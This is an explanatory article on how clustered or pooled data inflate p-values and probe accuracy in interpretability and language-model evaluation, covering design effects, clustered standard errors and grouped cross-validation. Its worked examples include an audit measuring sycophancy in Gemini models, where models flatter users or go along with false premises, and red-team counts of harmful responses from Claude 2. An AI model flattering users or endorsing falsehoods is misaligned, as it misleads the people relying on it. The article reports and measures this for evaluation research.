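# How pooled data and very large sample counts inflate evidence in interpretability experiments

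## P-values, sample size and independent observations

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network arrives at its output, mostly by recording and altering the numbers inside it. It now focuses mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and much of the work serves AI safety. A researcher may want to know which parts of a model carry social bias, or what changes inside it when training makes it behave badly. Such claims usually rest on the same statistical tests used in biology and psychology, where data are scarce and a study may have only a few dozen animals or a few hundred volunteers. A language model can generate a million rows of data in an afternoon. With that many rows, a standard test can return a p-value with forty zeros after the decimal point even when the pattern is weak or rests on only a few prompts.

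### From one prompt to thousands of numbers

A prompt is the text that a researcher feeds to the model. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model represents each token as a long list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks built from a stack of layers. Each layer revises the lists from the layer below and passes them up, and after the top layer the model produces a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate numbers that the layers produce are called activations.

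Each layer also contains several attention heads, parallel components that move information between token positions. For example, a head can carry a name from near the start of a prompt to the end, where it has to reappear. Researchers study a head by recording which positions it draws on, or by ablating it (switching it off) and measuring how the output changes. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, trained on activations to predict a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

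Even a very small model can produce a large number of measurements. DistilGPT2, which is very small by current standards, has 72 attention heads across six layers. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) used it for a replication with 200 examples per task. Scoring each head on each example would produce 14,400 numbers per task. DistilGPT2 also has 768 activations per token after each layer, so a single 100-token prompt yields 460,800 activations across the six layers.

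An observation here means one row of the data the researcher analyses, such as one head's score on one prompt. The number of observations therefore depends partly on how the researcher arranges the data. The same 14,400 scores could enter a test as 14,400 rows, 200 averages (one per prompt) or 72 averages (one per head), and a standard test would give a different p-value for each arrangement.

### What a p-value depends on

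In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. The model usually includes a null hypothesis, for instance that two quantities have no correlation, as well as assumptions about how the data arose, which are easier to forget. A tiny p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis and these assumptions taken together. If the model assumes 14,400 independent observations and the observations are in fact related, the p-value can be tiny even when the null hypothesis is true.

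Most tests compare an estimate with its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary if the study were repeated with new data. For the mean of n independent observations with standard deviation σ, the standard error is σ/√n, so quadrupling the number of observations halves it. A p-value can be small because the estimate is far from zero or because the standard error is small, and readers cannot tell which from the p-value alone.

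An effect size measures how large a difference or association is, and it does not grow merely because more data are collected. A gap of three percentage points between two models is an effect size. So are the correlation coefficient r, which ranges from −1 to 1, and r², the share of the variance in one quantity explained by a linear prediction from the other.

The standard test of a correlation turns r into the statistic

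t = r · √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

and reads the p-value off the t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For a fixed r, t grows roughly with the square root of n. Here is r = 0.05, a correlation that nobody could see in a scatter plot, at three sample sizes:

| Observations | t | p (two-sided) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | about 0.6 | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | about 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.25% |
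| 100,000 | 15.8 | about 10⁻⁵⁶ | 0.25% |

The relationship is the same in every row. Running about 1,400 prompts through DistilGPT2, which has 72 heads, would give as many observations as the bottom row. Wasserstein and Lazar explain that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough or the measurement precise enough, and that a large effect can produce an unimpressive p-value if the sample is small.

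The extra data do make the estimate more precise. With 100 observations, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about −0.15 to 0.24, which is consistent with no relationship or a modest one. With 100,000, it runs from 0.044 to 0.056, so we can be very confident that the correlation is very small. A reader who sees only the p-value of 10⁻⁵⁶ will probably think the correlation is large.

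### Clusters and pseudoreplication

All of this holds for independent observations. Two observations are independent when knowing how far one is above or below the average doesn't help you guess the other. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, illustrates this with height. Measuring ten unrelated people gives ten pieces of information about a population's average height, while measuring one person ten times gives only one.

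Measurements from a language model usually come in clusters, groups of observations that share a source and so tend to resemble one another. Several answers to one prompt share its topic and difficulty. Attention heads in one layer share their inputs, so *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) rejects a test that counts each head as a separate observation. Subsamples from one pool of data may share data points. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026), treating 64 overlapping subsamples as independent drove p far below 0.05.

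Pseudoreplication means treating related observations as independent in a statistical test. The term comes from ecology. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, described an imaginary test of whether maple leaves rot at different speeds at depths of one metre and ten metres in a lake. An ecologist puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth, waits a month, and finds a significant difference. The difference between the two spots may be real, but this doesn't show that depth caused it, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Hurlbert reviewed 176 published experiments and found the error in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used inferential statistics. Hurlbert (1993), in *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine*, recalled that one reviewer of the 1984 manuscript objected that "there is nothing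 new here", but biologists and statisticians adopted the term.

The ecologist's eight bags are good evidence about decay at that one spot, and are inadequate only for a claim about a whole depth. Whether a dataset has enough independent units therefore depends on the claim, because the independent unit is whatever we need many of to support that claim. A thousand answers to one prompt can establish how a model responds to that prompt. For a claim about how it responds to medical questions in general, those answers cover only one medical question. For a claim about language models as a class, even a thousand different prompts cover only one model.

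Neuroscientists have the same problem with cells and animals. Eleftheriou, Giachetti and colleagues (2025), in *Better statistical reporting does not lead to statistical rigour*, reviewed over 600 mouse studies of neurological disorders and found pseudoreplication in the majority. They calculated the false positive rate for a typical design with two groups, three mice per group and six cells per mouse, where half of the variance is between animals and half is between cells of the same animal. When there is no real difference between the groups, a t-test on the 36 cells gives a significant result at the usual 5% threshold 33% of the time. The Transmitter's *Sounding the alarm on pseudoreplication* describes this as a p-value of 0.05 that should have been 0.33. The two descriptions are equivalent because the correct p-value is the chance of a result at least that extreme when there is no effect.

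Lazic gives a more drastic example, in which two rats come from a population whose true mean on some measure is 50, and a researcher measures each rat ten times. A test of the hypothesis that the mean is 50 gives p = 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ when run on all 20 values, so it strongly rejects a hypothesis that is true. The same test on the two rats' averages gives p = 0.287. Measuring the same two rats more times would keep narrowing the incorrect confidence interval, which treats every value as independent, but would barely change the correct one, which is based on the two averages. Interpretability data often have the same structure, with many measurements from each of a few sources.

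A pseudoreplicated finding can still be true. *Statistical errors may taint as many as half of mouse studies* (Gholipour, 2018) describes a study in which researchers took ten neurons from each of 16 mice and analysed them as 160 data points. When the neuroscientist Peter Kind redid the analysis by animal, the result stayed significant. Large effects usually survive this correction, as Eleftheriou and colleagues note, but small ones deserve suspicion.

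### The design effect

How much evidence clustering costs depends on how alike the members of a cluster are. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, defines as the share of total variance that lies between clusters:

ρ = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters)

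ρ is 0 when observations from the same cluster are no more alike than observations from different clusters, and 1 when all observations in a cluster are identical. For Lazic's rats, the variance is 83.3 between clusters and 16.6 within them, so ρ is 0.83. ρ is also the ordinary correlation between two observations from the same cluster. Each observation can be modelled as an overall mean, plus a shift shared by its whole cluster, plus its own noise. The shift is the only random part that two members of a cluster share, so their covariance is the variance of the shift, and dividing that by the total variance gives ρ.

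From here the cost of clustering takes a few lines of algebra. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, set it out for repeated answers to one prompt, which they compare to members of one household in a survey. Take a cluster of m observations, each with variance σ². The variance of their sum is the sum of all their variances and covariances. There are m variances, each equal to σ², and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by m² turns the variance of the sum into the variance of the mean:

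Var(cluster mean) = [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With k such clusters, independent of one another, the overall mean has this variance divided by k. Writing n = km for the total number of observations:

Var(overall mean) = (σ²/n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the observations were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. The factor in brackets, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect, and the standard error grows by its square root. Anglin notes that when clusters differ in size, using the average size for m gives a reasonable approximation. The effective sample size is n divided by the design effect, which is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision as the clustered data.

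In the mouse example, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5, so the t-test's standard error is too small by a factor of about 1.87, the square root of 3.5. With 36 cells, the threshold for significance is 2.03 standard errors from zero. A difference that appears to be at this threshold is actually about 1.09 standard errors from zero, and chance produces one at least that large about 28% of the time. The rest of the 33% arises because cells from only three animals also understate how much mice vary.

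*Who Gets Named* (2026) examined when language models that answer from cited sources mention individuals by name. Four models answered each of 120 prompts five times, which produced 2,400 responses in clusters of 20, one per prompt. The intraclass correlation was 0.258, so the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.90, and the 2,400 responses provide about as much information as 407 independent ones.

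More responses to the same prompts would have helped very little. As m grows, the effective sample size of k clusters approaches k/ρ. For these 120 prompts that limit is 465, and only adding prompts would raise it. For a single prompt the limit is 1/ρ, which Bay and Yearick call the correlation ceiling. If ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size for one prompt always stays below ten. By a formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), reaching five requires 9 observations and reaching nine requires 81.

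The formula is exact for a mean. For a correlation, the design effect is roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ρ₂, where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the intraclass correlations of the two quantities, so clustering matters to the extent that both quantities cluster. If the 100,000 observations in the bottom row of the table came from 100 prompts, 1,000 from each, and both quantities had an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be about 91. The effective sample size would then be about 1,100, and the p-value for r = 0.05 would rise from 10⁻⁵⁶ to about 0.1.

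Clustering can also make a comparison more precise. If two models answer the same prompt, the prompt's difficulty affects both scores and cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other. The variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), smaller than the 2σ² for answers to unrelated prompts. *Who Gets Named* applies no design effect to its comparisons between models because the adjustment would go in the wrong direction. The effective sample size of a dataset therefore depends on the question the researcher is asking.

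### Three faults that need separate corrections

When a sample has fewer independent units than observations, treating every observation as independent leaves the estimate unchanged but makes the standard error too small. The design effect measures this problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that counting repeated generations from one prompt separately narrows the confidence interval and lowers the p-value without changing the point estimate.

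Pooling, which means treating rows from different conditions as one sample, can also create a correlation that is absent within each condition. Suppose a study uses formal and casual prompts, and casual wording raises both the activity of some attention head and the rate of biased answers. Suppose also that the two measurements are unrelated within each style. They will still be correlated in the pooled sample. Formal and casual style are regimes here, meaning conditions that can shift several measurements at once. The correlation is regime-driven because it comes mainly from the difference between the regimes' averages. Adding a thousand new prompts of each style would only make it more statistically significant.

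Presenting a small effect through its p-value is a reporting error, and it can occur even when a study has 100,000 independent observations from one regime. The table's r = 0.05 and its p-value of 10⁻⁵⁶ are then both sound, but the p-value does not show that the relationship matters.

A researcher can fix one of these problems without fixing the others. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Google's Gemini models, changed the unit of one test from single responses to prompts and still obtained p = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵³, which does not show how much the models differ. Analyzing casual and formal prompts separately removes the correlation caused by mixing the two styles, but the rows within each style may still come from a dozen prompts. Reporting only r = 0.05, without the p-value, makes the size of the effect clear, but the confidence interval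 is still too narrow if the rows are clustered, and the correlation may disappear within each style.

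## Prompts repeated across models: an audit of 8,830 sycophancy scores

The first version of the Gemini audit treated every response as an independent observation. For a revised version, the author measured how much the responses had in common and added a corrected sample size next to the original results.

The audit uses 350 prompts that invite a model to flatter the user or go along with something false or harmful. They fall into seven categories, including fishing for praise, flawed logic and unethical proposals. In one prompt, the user claims to have invented a colour called "Blellow" and wants to hear that it is a breakthrough. The author sent each prompt to eight Gemini variants from three generations (2.0, 2.5 and 3.0) under three system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text. One condition had no guardrail, one had a single direct instruction against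 flattery and false premises, and one had a long reasoning protocol. This produced 8,400 responses (350 × 8 × 3), and retries and extra runs without a guardrail brought the total to 8,830. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, one of the eight variants, then scored each response from 1 to 5 (worst) for sycophancy, untruthfulness and failure to refuse.

The average sycophancy score was 1.43 for generation 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. The author tested the difference with the Kruskal–Wallis method, which ranks all responses together and compares the groups' average ranks. It gave H = 293.57 and p = 1.8 × 10⁻⁶⁴.

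### Correcting the sample size

The same 350 prompts recur in every model and condition, and a prompt that draws flattery from one model tends to draw it from the others. The author found an intraclass correlation by prompt of 0.171. With 8,830 / 350 ≈ 25.2 responses per prompt, the design effect is

1 + (25.2 − 1) × 0.171 ≈ 5.1

The audit gives a design effect of 5.15 and an effective sample size of about 1,716. Standard errors grow by the square root of 5.15, so the author warns that the published confidence intervals are roughly 2.3 times too narrow. The overall mean is 1.60 with a standard deviation of 0.99, so a 95% interval that treats the responses as independent runs from 1.58 to 1.62. The corrected interval runs from 1.55 to 1.65, which is still narrow on a five-point scale.

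The factor of 2.3 does not apply to every interval in the audit, because the design effect depends on the number of responses per prompt behind each figure. Prompts that fish for praise scored 3.27 without a guardrail, with a published interval of 3.12 to 3.42. That condition has only about eight responses per prompt. At the same intraclass correlation, the design effect would be 2.3, which would multiply the standard error by 1.5 and widen the interval to about 3.04 to 3.50.

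The intraclass correlation may also differ there. The figure of 0.171 covers all conditions together, so the large drop in sycophancy under the guardrails counts as variation within prompts. Without the guardrails, prompts could well account for a larger share of the variance, although looking at a single category removes the differences between categories, which lowers that share. At an intraclass correlation of 0.4, the factor would be 2.0.

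### The ceiling set by 350 prompts

Would more responses have helped? For k prompts with m responses each, the limit of k/ρ on the effective sample size follows from dividing the top and bottom of its formula by m:

effective sample size = km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] = k / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

Only the last term depends on m, and it shrinks towards zero as m grows. The effective sample size for these 350 prompts therefore can't exceed 350 / 0.171, or about 2,050. The author had already collected 84% of the information that the prompts could provide about the overall mean. Doubling the number of responses per prompt would have raised the effective sample size from 1,716 to about 1,870, whereas collecting the same number of extra responses to 350 new prompts would have doubled it.

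Even this ceiling assumes that the 350 prompts are independent. The author wrote ten sample prompts per category and had a language model, Claude 4.5 Opus, generate the rest from them, so some are probably very similar. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance decisions, is an extreme case. It has about 45 variant questions for each rule it covers. Across 30 models, the intraclass correlation by rule averages 0.896 and the design effect is about 40, so the 45 questions from one rule provide about as much information as 1.1 independent questions.

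Scoring the same answer repeatedly also adds only limited evidence. Each sycophancy score in the Gemini audit combines three votes by the judge model, and the votes were unanimous about 97% of the time. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each item ten times on a dataset called VerifyBench, and the ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. More votes from the same judge reduce random error, but they don't remove any bias it has towards certain kinds of answer.

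Clustering by prompt can also make almost no difference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* used human votes between pairs of models on the Arena platform to compare ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for any correlation within prompts. The median ratio between the two was 1.000, and the 99th percentile was below 1.001. The design effect is close to 1 whenever clusters contain about one observation each or the intraclass correlation is near zero, so researchers have to measure the design effect for each dataset.

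### Comparing generations on the same prompts

The effective sample size of 1,716 applies to the overall mean but not to the audit's main result, because all three generations answered the same prompts.

If two generations answer every prompt equally often, the shift that each prompt gives to its responses cancels in the difference between their means. With n₁ and n₂ responses, the variance of the difference is

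σ²(1 − ρ) · (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

A test that treats all responses as independent uses σ² instead of σ²(1 − ρ), so here it slightly overestimates the variance. Multiplying that variance by a design effect of 5.15 would make the overestimate much larger.

Real prompts do not shift every model's scores equally. One prompt might elicit sycophancy only from generation 2.5, so the difference between generations varies from prompt to prompt. Extra responses to the same prompts do not average this variation away. A paired test accounts for it by comparing the generations within each prompt and treating the prompt as the independent unit.

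The author ran a test of this kind, the Friedman test. For each of the 350 prompts it ranks the three generations by their scores, and it then checks whether one generation ranks consistently higher or lower than chance would allow. The result was χ² = 243.49. With three groups, the p-value for both this statistic and H is e raised to minus half the statistic, which makes it easy to compare the possible analyses:

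| Analysis | Statistic | p |
|---|---|---|
| Responses as independent units | 293.57 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶⁴ |
| Paired by prompt | 243.49 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵³ |
| H divided by the design effect (wrong here) | about 57 | about 4 × 10⁻¹³ |

The p-value remains tiny in every row, so chance in the choice of prompts does not plausibly explain the difference. Dividing the Friedman statistic by its maximum, 350 × 2 = 700, gives an effect size of 0.35, on a scale from 0 (the prompts do not agree on any order of the generations) to 1 (they all give the same order). Generation 2.5 scored 0.40 points higher than 2.0 across all conditions and 0.74 points higher without a guardrail. The audit also reports a Cliff's δ of 0.19 for the two generations, which is small by the usual conventions. Cliff's δ here is the chance that a random response from 2.5 scores higher than one from 2.0, minus the chance of the reverse.

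The paired test supports a claim about these eight variants on prompts like these. A claim about generations, such as that Google's training methods for 2.5 made its models more sycophantic, needs many models per generation. The audit has two variants of 2.0, neither a Pro model, and three each of 2.5 and 3.0. On prompts that fish for praise, the three variants of 2.5 had the three highest scores. Randomly shuffling the generation labels among the eight variants would produce this result about 1.8% of the time (1 in 56). Adding prompts can't lower that figure, which is already too low because the author singled out 2.5 after seeing the scores. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that even with 11 to 20 models as clusters, tests at the 5% level have false positive rates of 8% to 12%.

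### Comparing different prompts

Comparisons between the audit's categories do need a design effect, because each prompt belongs to only one category and its effect on the scores cannot cancel out. For example, in *Who Gets Named*, models named an individual in 36.7% of responses to nine English prompts and 15.6% of responses to exact translations of those prompts into a local language. Treating all 360 responses as independent gave p = 7.3 × 10⁻⁶. Correcting for the design effect of 6.49 raised the p-value to 0.074.

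The nine translation pairs also allow a paired test, which randomly swaps the two languages within each pair to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the observed one. The test gave p = 0.095. English scored 21 points higher on average, but nine pairs are too few to rule out chance.

The design effect in a comparison like this should come from the variation within each group of prompts. Computing it from both groups together counts the difference between them as variation between prompts, so the correction reduces the evidence for the largest effects most. For one set of prompts about Vilnius in *Who Gets Named*, the design effect was 3.83 when computed within the groups and 5.35 when computed from both together.

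Even a paired test can use the wrong unit if the prompts come in related groups. *DiagnosticIQ* compared its top models question by question and rule by rule. Testing by question understated the p-value by a factor of about three, and none of the four closest comparisons was significant when tested by rule. A factor of three is surprisingly small for a benchmark with a design effect of 40. A p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.15 if the standard error grows by a factor of only 1.4, whereas a design effect of 40 would increase the standard error by a factor of 6.3. This is probably because questions from the same rule mostly share their difficulty, which affects both models and cancels in the comparison.

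### Sycophancy and untruthfulness

The Gemini audit also reports that sycophantic responses tend to be less truthful. Across all 8,830 responses, the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.40. Some of this correlation could come from differences among the seven categories, the eight variants and the three system prompts, which are all potential regimes.

The audit's statistical supplement gives the correlation separately for each generation (0.30, 0.41 and 0.50) but not for each category. The author did break down the correlation between response length and sycophancy by category, and the results suggest that the same breakdown would be worth doing here. In a sample of 1,200 responses, longer responses were slightly more sycophantic, with a correlation of 0.18. Within single categories, that correlation ranged from 0.55 for prompts that appeal to authority to −0.16 for prompts that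 fish for praise.

The published figures put a rough limit on how much of the pooled correlation of 0.40 could come from differences between prompts. The correlation at the prompt level is 0.47, and about 20% of the variance in sycophancy lies between the prompts' averages. (This is a little more than the intraclass correlation because an average of 25 responses still contains some noise.) Prompts contribute 0.47 × √(0.20 × s) to the pooled correlation, where s is the share of the variance in untruthfulness that lies between prompts. This contribution is at most 0.21, when s is 1. Rank correlations follow this formula only approximately, but at least half of the correlation appears to arise among responses to the same prompt. Differences between categories cannot explain that half, since every prompt has one category.

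Differences between system prompts could still produce a correlation between the sycophancy and falsehood scores. Average sycophancy was 2.21 without a guardrail, 1.42 with the reasoning protocol and 1.16 with the direct instruction. If the guardrails also made the responses more truthful, the two scores would fall together even if flattery and falsehood were unrelated under each system prompt. Calculating the correlation separately for each combination of category and system prompt would show whether this is the cause.

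The author acknowledges two other weaknesses that better statistics cannot fix. The same judge gave both scores in a single pass, so a bad impression on one could have affected the other. And 94% of responses received the best possible score for truthfulness, which means the correlation depends on the remaining 530 or so.

The author also tested whether the correlation had grown from 0.30 in generation 2.0 to 0.50 in generation 3.0. The test transforms each correlation r to z = artanh(r) and divides the difference by its standard error:

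Z = (z₂ − z₁) / √[1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3)]

With 2,340 and 3,265 responses, Z is 9.12, giving a p-value of 7 × 10⁻²⁰. The author cautions that this overstates the evidence because the formula assumes independent samples and both generations answered the same 350 prompts. Z is inflated because the formula counts every response within a generation as a separate unit, although each prompt has about seven responses for 2.0 and nine for 3.0. Sharing prompts between the generations is probably a smaller problem, since it would tend to push both correlations in the same direction and make their difference more stable.

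The formula also assumes that the scores are roughly normally distributed, and they are not. For generation 2.0 it implies a 95% interval of 0.26 to 0.33, but the audit reports 0.24 to 0.35. Using the audit's intervals would lower Z to about 6.5, still without any correction for clustering. The increase is probably real for these variants, but the evidence for a trend across generations again comes from only two variants at one end and three at the other.

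Pooling created a trend in an earlier version of the audit. To check the Gemini judge, the author had another model, DeepSeek V3, score some of the same responses. Gemini was stricter, but the gap between their scores seemed to shrink to 0.19 points for generation 3.0, and the author took this as a sign that the judge favoured its own generation. The figure for 3.0 included 200 responses from a later batch, in which the gap was only 0.02. The trend disappeared in the batch that covered all three generations, where the gaps were 0.56, 0.50 and 0.51.

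### Four prompts out of 328

Confusing prompts with responses also affects simple counts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines an older example from the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model. Anthropic tested the model on 328 harmful prompts held out from training. In four cases, the response scored as more harmful than a standard refusal.

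Four flagged prompts out of 328 is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but dividing four by 1,640 would be wrong because it mixes prompts with responses. It would give 0.24%, with an interval of about 0.07% to 0.62%, making the model look safer and the estimate more precise. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, there could be 4 to 20 bad responses. Kaur points out that the rate per response, which matters most to users, can't be calculated from the model card.

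Even if we knew the number of bad responses, the 1,640 responses would not count as 1,640 independent trials. According to the model card, one of the flagged prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses. Suppose all four flagged prompts did so and the other 324 never did. The intraclass correlation would then be about 0.5 and the design effect about 3, so the 1,640 responses would be worth about 550 independent ones. Sampling more responses from the same 328 prompts could raise that to at most about 660.

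This matters most when a test finds no harmful responses. If harmful responses come in clusters, a sample is more likely to miss them entirely, so a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it would be with the same number of independent responses. Kaur also warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula for a confidence interval, because that formula requires a whole number of independent trials. A beta-binomial model accounts for the clustering directly by letting the rate of harmful responses vary from prompt to prompt.

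### Clustered standard errors

Social scientists had a standard solution long before language models existed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed using it for model evaluations, which had mostly reported scores with no error bars. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. If they come in related groups, the squared standard error of the mean score is

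SE²(clustered) = SE²(naive) + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same cluster, s is a question's score and s̄ is the overall mean. When two related questions both score above the mean, or both below it, their product is positive and the standard error grows. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the naive standard error returns. The formula doesn't require the researcher to estimate an intraclass correlation or to assume that it is the same in every cluster.

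Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three evaluations. DROP and RACE-H include several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains the same math problems in ten languages. The last column below gives the approximate intraclass correlation that each ratio implies, calculated by inverting the design-effect formula.

| Evaluation | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE ÷ naive SE | Implied intraclass correlation |
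|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

On DROP, the correct confidence interval is three times as wide as the naive one, and the 9,622 questions provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Miller concluded that the intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading-comprehension tests were probably too narrow.

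For repeated answers to one question, Miller recommends averaging the answers first and computing the standard error from the averages. In the paper's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6, so the intraclass correlation is 1/3. Asking each question four times halves the variance of the mean score, and no amount of repetition can reduce it by more than two thirds. This is the same k/ρ ceiling as in the Gemini audit, here equal to three times the number of questions.

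When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends analysing the difference on each question, and clustering those differences if the questions come in groups. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to three or more models. Researchers can also use *evalci* (2026), a Python library that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole clusters at random from the data. AI companies have been slow to report the figures needed for these analyses. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, and no information on how strongly responses to the same prompt resembled one another.

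## Tokens, matrix cells and subsamples counted as observations

Each observation in the Gemini audit was a whole response. Interpretability researchers often extract thousands of rows of data from a single response, such as one list of activations per token or one number per pair of sentences. The number of rows then grows with the length of the text, while the number of responses stays the same.

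Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied which sentences matter in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, in *Thought Anchors*. They described each response with two matrices, where each cell holds the effect of one sentence on a later one. For the first matrix, they blocked the model's attention to a sentence and measured how much its predictions changed in each later sentence. For the second, they had the model rewrite the rest of the response 100 times, with and without the original sentence, and measured how often each later sentence, or one with a similar meaning, still appeared. If both methods capture real dependencies, the two matrices should correlate.

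There were 20 responses, and each matrix had between 1,000 and 40,000 cells. The average response had 144 sentences, which gives 144 × 143 / 2, or about 10,300, pairs of an earlier and a later sentence. Pooling the cells of all 20 responses would give roughly 200,000 observations.

### Eleven against nine

Paul Bogdan, one of the study's two first authors, has used a hypothetical result to illustrate the problem. Suppose the two matrices correlate positively in 11 responses and negatively in the other 9. A sign test gives the probability that 20 fair coins would split at least this unevenly, which is p = 0.82. Now suppose that each response has 10,000 cells and that each cell is counted as a separate observation. The split becomes 110,000 against 90,000. For 200,000 fair coins, the standard deviation of the number of heads is √(200,000 × ¼) ≈ 224, so 110,000 is about 45 standard deviations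 above the expected 100,000. The p-value would be around 10⁻⁴³⁶, even though the split would have been exactly even if one of the 11 positive correlations had been negative.

Bogdan and his co-authors instead calculated one correlation per response, for a total of 20. Bogdan says 18 of the 20 were positive, which gives a sign-test p-value of about 0.0004. The paper reports 19 of 20, which would make p about 0.00004. It also reports a mean rank correlation of 0.20, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.27. The usual formula applied to 200,000 independent cells would have produced an interval about 18 times narrower.

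Computing one correlation per response also avoids treating the cells within a matrix as independent. The 10,300 pairs come from only 144 sentences, and a very important sentence can raise all the cells in its row. A p-value for a single response, based on its 10,300 cells, would therefore also be too small. Averaging removes the need to estimate how strongly the cells are related, although a multilevel model would be the more formal solution.

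Even 20 may overstate the number of independent units. Bogdan and colleagues chose ten math problems and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. If the two responses to a problem always gave correlations of the same sign, 18 of 20 responses would amount to 9 of 10 problems, and p would be 0.02. The evidence is still fairly good, but it comes from one model, on problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time.

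### Probes that recognise the response

Related observations can inflate a probe's accuracy as well as a p-value. Bogdan demonstrated this with R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. He recorded its activations after layer 10 at every token while it responded to 50 multiple-choice questions, which produced over 10,000 examples. A simple classifier trained to identify which response each token came from was right over 90% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. A random forest reached 65%.

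He tested the classifiers with five-fold cross-validation. He split the examples at random into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been the test set. When the examples are tokens, each response has tokens in both the training and test sets. A test token from a 200-token response has about 160 others from the same response in the training set. About 96% of test tokens have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, and neighbouring tokens tend to have very similar activations.

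Suppose a researcher now wants to know if activations partway through a response can be used to predict whether the final answer will be correct. Every token in a response gets the same label, correct or incorrect, so a classifier that can identify which response a token came from can use that response's label. If it identifies the response for 90% of tokens and guesses on the rest, it will be right about 95% of the time. It would be just as accurate if the researcher had assigned each response's label by tossing a coin.

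A linear probe can easily exploit this. With d activations per token, a weighted sum plus a constant can reproduce any labelling of up to d + 1 points, unless the points are affinely dependent (for example, if three lie on one line). R1-Qwen-1.5B has 1,536 activations per token at each layer, and there are only 50 responses. If the tokens of each response lie close together, the probe has more than enough weights to memorise a label for each response.

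The remedy is to split by response, putting all tokens from one response in the same fold. The probe is then tested only on responses that were not in its training data, so with coin-toss labels it would score about 50%.

Grouped cross-validation corrects the probe's score but doesn't improve the probe. The probe can still learn quirks of individual responses during training, and Bogdan warns that adding more tokens from the same responses may make the probe worse. In one project he kept only one data point per response. Counting tokens also overstates the score's precision. If a probe tends to get whole responses right or wrong, an accuracy of 70% on 50 responses has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, whereas treating their 10,000 tokens as independent would give about 0.5.

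### How much leakage matters in practice

Sometimes the group that has to stay together is larger than one response. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tested ways to detect wrong answers on ScientistQA, a benchmark with several questions about each person. They compared a random split of the questions with one that kept all questions about a person together. One detector was a probe on activations from the middle of the model. The other was their own method, which removes influential keywords from the question and tracks how the model's preference between two answers changes. The scores below are AUROC values, the probability that a detector ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5.

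| Model | Probe, split by person | Probe, random split | Keyword method, split by person | Keyword method, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.765 | 0.904 | 0.908 | 0.917 |
| Mistral | 0.681 | 0.867 | 0.824 | 0.846 |
| Qwen | 0.713 | 0.863 | 0.861 | 0.887 |

On Mistral, the probe appears to be the better detector under the random split, but it falls 14 points behind when each person's data are kept together. Tong and colleagues caution that the grouped scores come from five-fold cross-validation, while the random ones come from single held-out sets. Their text also gives a different value, 0.730, for the first figure in the table. Neither discrepancy comes close to explaining gaps of 14 to 19 points.

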